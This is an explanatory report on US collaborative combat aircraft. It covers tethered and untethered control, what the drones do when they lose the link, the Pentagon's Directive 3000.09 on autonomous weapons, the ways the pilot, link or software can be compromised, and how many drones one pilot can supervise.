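# Tethered and untethered collaborative combat aircraft: what happens when the pilot, the link or the software is compromised

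## What collaborative combat aircraft are and what a tether is

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that fights in a team with crewed aircraft. A pilot in one of the crewed aircraft, called the controlling pilot, gives it tasks by radio, and onboard software handles the flying and some of the tactics. The CCA is tethered as long as a human can direct or stop it over a working link. It is untethered when it continues the mission without a live link, within limits people set beforehand. The difference matters most in contested airspace, where an enemy can shoot at aircraft, jam their radios and deceive their sensors.

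Collaborative combat aircraft are intended mostly for jobs that crewed fighters do today. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. The only missile the two American types have fired so far is the AIM-120, a radar-guided weapon for use against other aircraft. They fired it at simulated targets over the Mojave Desert in July and November 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

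### Why air forces want them

The US Air Force wants CCAs mostly because they cost less than fighters. By 2022 its fleet was less than half its 1990 size, and roughly 80% of its fighters had exceeded their design lives, according to figures in *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. New fighters cost too much to fill the gap. An F-35 costs the Pentagon $80–110 million. The Air Force set out to buy CCAs for about a third of that, or around $30 million each, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that officials say they are beating that figure. CCAs may also save money after purchase, because crews can train for CCA missions in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and wear out more slowly.

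CCAs are too expensive to be disposable. A forerunner of the programme aimed for $3 million per aircraft, but the later estimate was $25–30 million, which CSIS points out is roughly the cost of an MQ-9 Reaper drone. Removing the pilot doesn't guarantee a low price. A Global Hawk reconnaissance drone can cost $130 million or more, largely because of its sensors. At $30 million each, a commander can accept losing some CCAs to enemy missiles, but losing one every time a radio drops out would be much harder to accept.

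The other main argument for CCAs is that they would enlarge the fleet. China's long-range missiles and air defences have made it harder for the US Air Force to control the air, and a larger fleet could overwhelm those defences. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, also expects CCAs to help by confusing enemy aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commanders can also send CCAs within missile range without risking a pilot on board. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that CCAs would add to crewed fighters, not replace them. An early planning figure was two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters.

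### The programme in December 2026

In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build test aircraft. Their prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, and the Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 Vengeance, and Anduril makes the FQ-44 Fury. F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed; the prototypes have an extra Y in their designations. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first Ohio-built Fury had left Anduril's production line by the end of July.

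The planned fleet keeps growing. Frank Kendall, the previous Air Force secretary, spoke of more than 100 aircraft on order or delivered by 2029. The U.S. Air Force's contract announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, gave over 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September 2026, Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, said "at least 500" would be in service by 2032. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) called this a step up from recent plans. Going from 150 to 500 in two or three years would require roughly 115 to 175 new aircraft a year. CSIS puts the capacity of the F-35 production line at about 150 a year.

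For 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for $2.37 billion for the CCA programme, including $996.5 million to begin buying aircraft. *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, estimates that the purchase money would cover around 40 aircraft if the price of each falls below $25 million, though the same money must also cover spare parts. A second batch, Increment 2, is still in its concept phase. That phase could end by May 2027, and up to six designs could go forward, according to Novelly (2026) in *Up to six designs could move ahead*.

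In early December two aircraft of each type flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise alongside crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, estimated the trip at roughly 1,785 miles and noted that neither type can refuel in the air. The Air Force expects to field operational CCAs only toward the end of the decade. Neither type has flown in combat, so any evidence about how they fail under attack must come from tests, simulations and other kinds of aircraft.

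Other countries are building similar machines. Australia has Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which flew in the American-led exercise Valiant Shield in 2026 but is not part of the US programme. Turkey has Baykar's Kızılelma. Airbus is working with the American firm Kratos on a version of the Valkyrie drone for Germany, and the German start-up Helsing is developing its own jet, the CA-1 Europa. The Netherlands instead signed a letter of intent to join the American effort, according to a news digest from AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' institute. China has shown its GJ-11 stealth drone in formation with crewed fighters, and Russia built the S-70 Okhotnik to accompany its Su-57.

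### Autopilot and mission autonomy

A CCA has two layers of software. The autopilot holds height and speed, follows a heading and lands the aircraft. Mission autonomy makes the tactical choices, such as where to fly relative to the crewed fighter, where to point the sensors and how to close on a target. It sends these choices to the autopilot as manoeuvres to fly.

The main reason for separating flight software from the other modules is that engineers must certify it as safe. This takes so long that companies and governments tend to freeze the code after certification. According to CSIS, the certified part can stay largely unchanged under the CCA design while vendors replace other modules.

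The Air Force also buys the aircraft and the mission autonomy software separately. Six companies may compete to supply the software, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have production awards for the first six-month round. The Air Force plans to pick a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. A government-owned set of standards, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, is meant to let any vendor's software run on any of the aircraft. Shield AI set some precedent for this when it got its Hivemind software working in 180 days on a Kratos Firejet, a small jet from another manufacturer.

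Because of this split, a CCA with a working autopilot can fly perfectly while its mission autonomy sends it after the wrong target, and nothing in how it flies would reveal the error. Two airframes are in production, so a cracked wing joint on the Fury need not ground the Vengeance. But if both types run the same primary mission autonomy, one flaw in that software could disable both at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

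### The tether as a scale

"Autonomous" is an imprecise term here. CSIS uses it for aircraft that can follow orders in a complex mission without step-by-step instructions, but that definition doesn't specify who decides to shoot. It helps to treat the tether as a scale and ask what happens at each point when radio contact is lost. The last column of the table does not take into account any lost-link rule, which is the drone's programmed response to losing contact, such as flying home, waiting or continuing.

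| Degree of control | What the human does | What silence on the link means |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Flies the aircraft from a distance | Nobody is flying; the autopilot has to take over |
| Orders to a semi-autonomous drone | Sets tasks and picks targets | The drone can finish its current task but gets no new target |
| Approval of each shot | Says yes or no to targets that the software proposes | No approval arrives, so the drone holds fire |
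| Supervision with a veto | Watches, and stops a shot if it looks wrong | No veto can arrive, so the drone may fire |
| Action alone within preset limits | Sets the area, the time and the permitted targets before the mission | Nothing changes |

A drone that needs approval to fire can't shoot when the enemy jams its radio. If it is instead allowed to fire unless the pilot vetoes the shot, jamming blocks the veto, and the drone can still attack the enemy or anyone it mistakes for the enemy. When the link is working, the two arrangements can look almost the same from the cockpit.

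American policy draws its main line at the same place. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input (cited by CSIS). A weapon that a human can veto still counts as autonomous under the directive, which calls it "operator-supervised". The Air Force describes its CCAs as semi-autonomous, and a 2024 CSIS paper judged that human control over targets would probably keep them outside the definition. The paper also warned that a relatively minor software update might be enough to make them autonomous, although the need for senior officials' approval would make that change far harder politically.

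Before the Department of Defense updated its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stressed that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase it did not contain. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Another update was pending in mid-2026, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely confuse the terms for different degrees of autonomy.

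A CCA can be at different points on the scale for different tasks. It might navigate and keep formation with no human input but need approval for every missile, and a commander could loosen or tighten either setting during a mission. The person controlling it can also change. The US services want to pass control of CCAs back and forth among themselves, according to Trevithick and Altman, and the Air Force is developing a portable ground station. This makes it less likely that a drone ends up with nobody in charge, but the drone must then accept orders from more than one person and distinguish all of them from an impostor.

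### Three points of compromise

An enemy can attack a CCA through its operator, its link or its software. In this report, a compromise is any state in which enemy action stops one of the three from doing its job. The same failure without enemy action is a fault. The Department of Defense directive covers both, calling for designs that guard against interference by "unauthorized parties", tampering, spoofing and "unintended engagements".

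The side that owns the drone can lose it, keep one that fights worse than it should, or have one that does harm by attacking the wrong target or helping the enemy. Harm is usually the worst of these, since a lost CCA costs up to about $30 million, while a CCA that shoots down a friendly fighter costs more than that and kills someone.

If the enemy shoots down the controlling pilot, the drone stops receiving commands even if its radio still works, just as if someone had jammed it. Whether it then comes home or goes missing depends on its lost-link rule. If a fighter controls two CCAs, one missile can cut off both. An overloaded pilot is a milder problem. Each person has a fan-out, the number of drones they can supervise before some go unattended, and beyond that number the drones wait for late approvals. Misleading the pilot is more serious, because a pilot with a false picture of the battle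 can approve a shot at a friend, and the drone will carry out the order correctly. Impersonation could be worse still, because an enemy who passed for the controlling pilot would have whatever authority the tether gives that pilot, and a tighter tether gives more.

Jamming the link mostly causes the drone to be lost or makes it less useful. The drone misses warnings, new targets and permission to fire, and how much this matters depends on where the drone sits on the scale. Interception is harder to notice, because the drone keeps working normally while the enemy learns its position or plans. The harm comes later, in an ambush or a wasted attack. Falsified messages can cause any of the three effects: a false recall takes a drone out of the fight, a false position can lead to its loss, and a false target can turn its weapons on the wrong people.

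Software is harder to monitor than the pilot or the link. An enemy can deceive it with decoys or misleading signals, without changing the code. The drone might then waste its missiles, fly into a trap or mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. An enemy can also tamper with the program or its data, perhaps long before take-off, which could cause anything from a crash to an attack on the wrong target. If either method works on every copy of a program, an enemy who finds it once can use it against hundreds of aircraft.

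The choice of tether therefore changes which compromise matters most. A CCA that needs approval for each shot depends on the pilot, the link and the software all working at the same moment, but the pilot has a chance to catch the software's mistakes. Jamming poses little threat to an untethered CCA, but nobody can correct it if its software is wrong. The directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its set time, area and other limits to break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. An untethered CCA can only break off, and it relies on its own software to recognise that it should.

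## The US rules for a drone that loses contact with its pilot

The Air Force sets the lost-link rule, which determines what an American CCA does when it loses radio contact, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 limits what the aircraft may shoot at. Neither rule is settled. Air Force leaders described a more tightly controlled aircraft in 2024 than they had in 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

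### From two modes to "tight control"

In March 2023, the Air Force wanted CCAs that could fly tethered or untethered. DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations* reported four generals' views. Major General Scott Jobe, a planning director at Air Combat Command, used "tether" to mean more than the radio link. Some CCAs would match a fighter's speed and range and fly close to it. Others would operate from different places or team with other drones, which would give the enemy more to track.

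Jobe wanted a human to approve or supervise the drone's actions. He expected jamming to make that impossible at times, so planners had also prepared for the drones to stay "effective in the fight" on their own. The drones would then rely on their software and on rules of engagement, the orders that set out when force is allowed. Jobe didn't say whether a drone that had lost contact could attack new targets, though his mention of rules of engagement suggests he was thinking about the use of weapons.

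Brigadier General Dale White, who oversaw the purchase of CCAs, thought mission planners should have the flexibility to choose how a drone responds to a lost link, rather than having the aircraft's design fix the response. Major General Heather Pringle, head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted software reliable enough under jamming for crews to trust it. Major General Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, said a drone that unexpectedly lost contact might fly back to base or move to a position where it could regain the link. Safety came first for his teams because they were flying test aircraft over the United States at the time.

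By September 2024, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, had told reporters that armed CCAs had to be under "tight control", according to Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024). For him that included line-of-sight communications, meaning a direct radio path not blocked by terrain or the curve of the Earth. The default he had in mind was for a CCA that lost contact to return to base. He acknowledged that this would take it out of the fight, which he didn't want. He also expected the controlling aircraft to have a pilot on board for some time.

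Jobe and Kendall both put a human in charge while the link worked, but once it failed, Jobe's drone would stay in the fight and Kendall's would go home. Kendall was talking about armed aircraft attacking targets, so his remarks don't settle what a CCA carrying only sensors or a jammer should do. A default may also leave commanders free to choose something else for a particular mission.

### Choosing a lost-link rule

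Flying home is the safest rule for the drone's own side. The drone can't attack the wrong target, the Air Force keeps the aircraft, and friendly missile crews can know its route in advance. But an enemy can remove the drone from the battle by jamming its link, and a single powerful jammer might send home every CCA within range, even if their pilots are unharmed. This is a bigger problem far from base, since a drone that took hours to reach the fight can't quickly return to it. And if the route home is always the same, an enemy who learns it can wait along it.

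Dertien's other option, moving to regain contact, suits short breaks, such as when a mountain or the aircraft's own wing blocks the signal for a few seconds. Sending a drone home for that would be wasteful. The drone could instead climb, turn back toward the controlling pilot or leave the jammed area. But this burns fuel, neither production CCA can refuel in the air, and an aircraft circling near the enemy is easy to shoot. Planners must also choose how long a break must last before it counts as a lost link. Too short a limit sends drones home over brief interference, but with too long a limit, a drone may fly on for minutes while nobody can stop it.

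A CCA could also carry on with jobs that don't involve firing. Decoys work without a link, and so do jammers if planners have already chosen the radars to disrupt. Reconnaissance loses much of its value, because the drone can't send anything back until it regains contact.

It is harder to decide what the drone should do with its weapons. If the pilot had already picked a target when the link broke, the drone could finish that attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons that lose contact with their operators from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. In an interrupted attack, a person has still chosen the target. But the pilot can't call the drone off after learning that the target is friendly, so any approval that outlasts the link should probably expire quickly.

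Letting the drone choose new targets preserves the most combat power and is the only rule that makes jamming the link nearly pointless. It is also the only rule under which a software error can lead directly to an attack on someone no human selected.

Planners can combine these rules. A CCA might finish an approved attack, spend a few minutes trying to reconnect, and then act as a decoy until its fuel runs low. An enemy would gain less by jamming the link than under Kendall's default, and the drone still wouldn't choose its own targets. Kendall might still object, because he ruled out "uncontrolled" engagements and made no exception for attacks already under way.

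### Control by satellite

In a test that General Atomics announced in May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 directed one of the company's MQ-20 Avenger drones in flight. The Air Force has used the jet-powered Avenger as a stand-in for CCAs for more than five years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, the pilot entered commands on a tablet, and a satellite in low Earth orbit relayed them to the drone. The commands included tactical manoeuvres and new coordinates, and the drone sent back its location, altitude and velocity.

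This was not the line-of-sight link that Kendall had asked for, although two aircraft can be far apart and still have line of sight if both are high up. The usual formula for the radio horizon, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can therefore be about 820 km apart. If the drone descends to 300 metres to hide from radar, the limit falls to about 480 km. For a parked fighter and a drone at 10,000 metres, it is about 420 km. Jamming and limited transmitter power can shorten these distances.

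The curve of the Earth will rarely come between a fighter and the CCAs flying with it, so Kendall's condition mainly keeps control with someone fairly close by. This makes the link harder to jam, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A signal sent from 50 km away reaches the drone with four times the power of one sent by the same transmitter from 100 km.

The satellite test shows that line of sight isn't technically necessary, but it is weak evidence that the Air Force has dropped Kendall's line-of-sight condition. The account came from the manufacturer, the F-35 never left the ground, and the reported commands did not include firing a weapon. Kendall set the condition specifically for armed CCAs, so the Air Force could let a pilot reposition a drone by satellite and still require a direct link before it fires.

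Distance may push the Air Force toward satellites anyway. In text accompanying a draft defence bill in May 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee warned that Chinese long-range weapons could make it risky to launch CCAs from the island chain nearest China. They wrote that the services might need CCAs able to deploy themselves from the continental United States. On such a flight, a CCA would spend hours far from any fighter. It would need a satellite link, a series of controllers along the way or permission to fly that part alone, none of which would require it to choose targets.

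A satellite could also let someone on the ground take over if the enemy shot down the controlling pilot. But the satellite network would become another target for jamming and intrusion.

### The argument that a tether defeats the purpose

Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, writing as test pilots, criticised the tethered approach in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, published in the summer 2025 issue of the Air Force journal *Æther*. They argued that a CCA tethered to a pilot loses the main advantage that autonomy was supposed to bring. But they also expect untethered CCAs to fail, because today's software perceives combat too poorly, and has too little combat data to learn from, to fight alone.

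Browne and colleagues first object that a tethered CCA stops being useful where an enemy may jam its communications, and they consider operating there the core purpose of autonomy. Tethering also adds supervision to the work of a pilot who is already under extreme strain.

Browne and colleagues then ask how many of the studies behind the planned fleet assumed untethered drones, or simulated tethered ones with unrealistically good software. The conclusions of any such studies might not apply to the aircraft the Air Force is buying. Browne and colleagues don't count them, so their question gives a reason to check the studies but doesn't prove them wrong.

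Browne and colleagues' most concrete objection is that when one pilot directs several CCAs, an enemy who destroys that pilot's aircraft removes all of them from the battle, so each extra drone makes the pilot a more valuable target. This became more pressing in 2024, when Kendall said the Air Force was discussing more than the roughly three to five CCAs per fighter it had previously envisioned. Jamming might have a similar effect. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that network design could change how much this matters, and they call the subject understudied.

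Browne and colleagues also describe the shift between 2023 and 2024 as a full reversal, from heavy reliance on machine autonomy to "complete reliance on tethering". The 2023 statements don't support that. They quote a phrase about flying untethered with a high level of autonomy, but the same sentence in DefenseScoop's article also had CCAs flying tethered to crewed jets, and it limited untethered flight to "when required". Jobe said plainly that the Air Force would have both. Browne and colleagues' account of the lost-link rule is better supported, because going home did replace staying in the fight.

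One reply to the rest of their argument is that CCAs have purposes besides working alone. Browne and colleagues mention that cheap aircraft without pilots can absorb losses and distract the enemy, and a tethered CCA can do both. It can also carry extra missiles while the link works. Whether tethering defeats the purpose depends on how often the enemy can break the link, and for how long. The Air Force still gets most of what it paid for if breaks are short and rare, but the officers are largely right if an enemy can jam a whole region for hours.

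Handing control to another aircraft would partly answer the objection about the controlling pilot. The US services already want to pass control of CCAs among themselves, so the loss of one fighter need not send all its drones home. The new controller must be within reach, have attention to spare and know what the drone was doing, and the drone must be able to authenticate the new controller. A handover planned before take-off would be much easier than one arranged after the first pilot has stopped answering. Even a planned handover would do little against jamming, which might block the new controller's signal too.

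Spreading the drones among more pilots would make each pilot a less valuable target, but it would tie up more crewed fighters. The enemy also has to work out which fighter is controlling the drones, and radio traffic may reveal it. Without published tests under jamming, it is hard to know how much any of these measures would help.

Browne and colleagues recommended buying only enough early CCAs for realistic experiments. They wanted to keep highly autonomous aircraft in development until they had proved useful in combat, and to spend more on data links, better operator controls and crewed fighters. The Air Force has since moved much faster, putting both designs into production and planning for hundreds of aircraft. If most of those aircraft remain tethered, the controlling pilot's vulnerability will matter more than it did when the officers wrote.

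### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain model. The software may still find and track targets, suggest them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot. A pilot could therefore send a CCA against four particular fighters and leave the order of attack to its software.

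The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons but exempts some kinds. It applies to a CCA roughly as follows.

| What the CCA does | How the directive classes it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a target the pilot selected, even if the link breaks during the attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Intercepts missiles aimed at a crewed fighter while a human can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
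| Defends itself or another drone against missiles while a human can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |
| Chooses enemy radars to jam, without a human | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor physically destructive | No |
| Attacks any aircraft of a given model inside a set area | Autonomous | Yes |

The original 2012 directive let supervised weapons defend crewed vehicles from on board. The 2023 revision added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence, in which one platform can protect another. Both exemptions could be useful to CCAs, but they depend on an operator who can intervene, so a CCA relying on either would presumably have to stop firing once its link broke.

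The Department of Defense's 2012 directive also required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not attack targets an operator hadn't selected. The 2023 version has no such clause. Its closest equivalent is the general requirement, described earlier, to break off an attack or get more input when the weapon can't complete the attack within its limits.

Dropping the clause probably changed less than it might seem. A CCA that began choosing targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, even if crews rarely use the autonomous one, unless an exemption applies. Kendall's tethered aircraft would avoid that review, while the flexible aircraft of 2023 would need it if its untethered mode included choosing targets. The revised text is less clear,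 though, because testers must now work through several definitions to reach the same answer they could get by checking a design directly against the old clause. Neither version specifies where a drone should fly after losing contact, so the Air Force can choose whether it goes home, waits or continues.

The Pentagon played down the 2023 changes. Its official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged, and Breaking Defense also reported no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but pointed out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the new wording doesn't let another machine fill that role.

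A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that commanders can exercise judgement over force, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, and that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target. Lawyers must examine it, and testers must assess it under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures. Its developers must also show, before it enters service, that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A prototype can fly in tests and exercises before the second approval,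 because these don't count as entering service.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. CCAs could often raise this question, because their mission autonomy is meant to be replaceable. The directive gives no numerical threshold for "substantially", so officials would have to judge whether a new program was an ordinary update or, in effect, a new weapon.

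The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A war in which jamming kept forcing CCAs to return home would be an obvious occasion to ask for a waiver. A legislative provision would require the secretary of defense to report each waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it would last.

Outsiders can see little of this process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of unsuccessful attempts to learn how the Pentagon was carrying out the reviews. A CCA that officials class as semi-autonomous needs no senior review. But the directive calls for officials to document that classification before formal development and again before the weapon enters service, so a record should exist even if the public never sees it.

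### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline for the update in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The latest confirmed version of the directive is from January 2023.

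The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over force. An earlier dispute gave some grounds for concern. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

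CSIS wants a broader definition that would treat the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That could matter for a tethered CCA. Suppose one program identifies an aircraft as hostile, another assigns a CCA to attack it, and a pilot approves the suggestion within seconds. The CCA is semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions because the pilot selected the target, even though software identified the aircraft and suggested the attack.

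A revision could affect CCAs without mentioning them. More exemptions or less testing could make it easier for the Air Force to add an untethered firing mode. If the Pentagon instead restored the 2012 clause, designers would again have an explicit rule for lost communications. Congress may also act, since the draft defence bills for fiscal 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

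The Pentagon may struggle to enforce whatever rules it adopts. A congressional watchdog found that weapons and other projects using AI didn't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That office doesn't approve weapons under Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy. Annual revisions would add to the thinly staffed office's work.

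### Whether to require human control

One reason to require human control is that software can't detect some of its own mistakes. Browne and colleagues write that AI systems under attack often report high confidence in wrong answers, so a deceived CCA might not hold fire. A pilot with separate information might notice that the target is friendly. Requiring a human decision also makes it clearer who is responsible for an attack. It could make operations with allies easier too, since British defence doctrine calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. And if the link fails, a drone that can't choose new targets is unlikely to start attacking the wrong side. This argument assumes that the pilot has enough time and accurate information to make a real decision, which a formal requirement can't guarantee.

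The argument against the rule is that an enemy who can jam the link can decide when American drones stop fighting. If they all go home, the crewed fighters lose support when they may need it most, so a rule meant to protect people could put pilots in more danger. Rivals may also accept fewer limits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the pressure that competitors' weapons could put on the United States, even as more countries call for regulation or a ban. The directive doesn't aim for the lowest possible risk, and its definition of failure explicitly rejects "never engaging targets" as the way to reduce it. But the argument works only if the software is good enough to fight without correction. It is therefore strongest for jamming radars, acting as a decoy and intercepting missiles, where a mistake is less likely to kill someone, and weakest for attacks on crewed aircraft.

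## The pilot as supervisor: the 2026 F-22 tests and the limits of attention

Whether a pilot has time to make real decisions depends partly on how many drones need attention. Flight tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that an F-22 pilot can direct one drone from the cockpit. The number of drones a pilot could supervise in contested airspace is much less clear, and an enemy may be able to reduce it without destroying anything.

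### The F-22 flight of October 2026

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot took control of a prototype Fury in flight. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters had flown beside both types of CCA that summer but hadn't controlled them. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback" who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single drone. The Fury's software determined how to carry them out, and the aircraft performed what the Air Force described as dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

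An earlier test, in February 2026, gives a better idea of what such directives might be. An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, the CCA stand-in from the satellite test. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, the pilot could order it to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat. These orders differ in how many decisions they leave to the drone. A new waypoint specifies exactly where it should go. An order to patrol leaves the software to choose headings, speeds and turns throughout the patrol, and an order to engage a threat also leaves it most of the tactics.

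The pilot in October probably used a tablet to give the orders. In a 2025 test with the Avenger, an F-22 pilot used a tablet connected to the fighter's communications equipment, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025). The defence news site TWZ describes tablets as the early favourite for controlling CCAs but reports doubts about how well they work in single-seat jets. The F-22 has one seat, so nobody else on board can manage the drone while the pilot flies or fights.

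The October flight used only one drone, so it couldn't show how a pilot divides attention among several. The drone only simulated combat, and the Air Force's description doesn't mention jamming of the link or false messages. The Air Force tested weapons separately, and after the Fury's missile test in July it stressed that it had kept human oversight of the weapon's release, according to Air Force Materiel Command. A pilot who had to direct several drones, watch for real threats and decide on shots would have a much harder job than the pilot in the October flight.

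### Three drones or eight

The Air Force hasn't made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per fighter (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). In March 2023, General Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said pilots should learn to work with one CCA before taking on two or more, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

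The higher numbers come largely from industry. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (Penney, 2022) cited industry studies suggesting that six or seven tethered CCAs could accompany each crewed aircraft. Lockheed Martin told investors in October 2024 that it was working on technology to let its F-35 control up to eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*. Three months later its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the F-35 could already do so. On the same day Joseph Kunkel, an Air Force general, said the service had expected small ratios but was finding the workable number to be "bigger than we thought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*.

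Lockheed's figure is weak evidence of how many drones a pilot can manage. A fighter's equipment may be able to send orders to eight drones even if the pilot can't keep track of them, and Lockheed was hoping to sell its own drones to the Air Force. Kunkel had no such interest, but he didn't give a number. Penney, who favours large teams, also warned that pilots won't find CCAs useful if managing them interferes with the pilots' main job enough to endanger the mission.

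On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey gave a similar warning at a military simulation conference. Cropsey is the military deputy in the office that oversees the Air Force's purchases, research and testing. He said the mental load on operators in general already overwhelms them in real time. Once the Air Force connects everything to the cockpit, he added, "we risk drowning people in the data".

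Cropsey wants a CCA's controls to be like those of a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He said that if choosing what to shoot isn't largely intuitive in the heat of battle, the designers probably haven't finished. He also wants people to make decisions faster. Both aims could conflict with human control, because the quickest and most intuitive response to a software suggestion is often to accept it. Cropsey was describing a risk, and Trevithick doesn't report him giving a maximum number of drones or citing a test in which pilots failed. But Cropsey helps run the organisation that buys the aircraft, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

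### Calculating fan-out

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it before turning to another.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

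Suppose a CCA can manage alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the pilot's attention. While the first drone works alone, the pilot can attend to five others for 20 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out is 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6.

Suppose an enemy jams the link on and off. The drones miss updates about the battle, so the pilot has to check on them more often, and the neglect time falls to 40 seconds. The fan-out becomes 40 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3, so the pilot can supervise only half of a six-drone team, even though none has been shot down. If the pilot kept rotating through all six, each drone would be alone for 100 seconds of every two-minute round. It can cope alone for only 40 seconds, so it would be overdue for attention for half of each round.

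These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that supervising drones is the pilot's only job. If flying the F-22 and watching for threats take up half the pilot's attention, the fan-out halves too, from six drones to three with a clear link and from three to one and a half under jamming, which in practice means one. A pilot turning hard to escape a missile may have no attention to spare.

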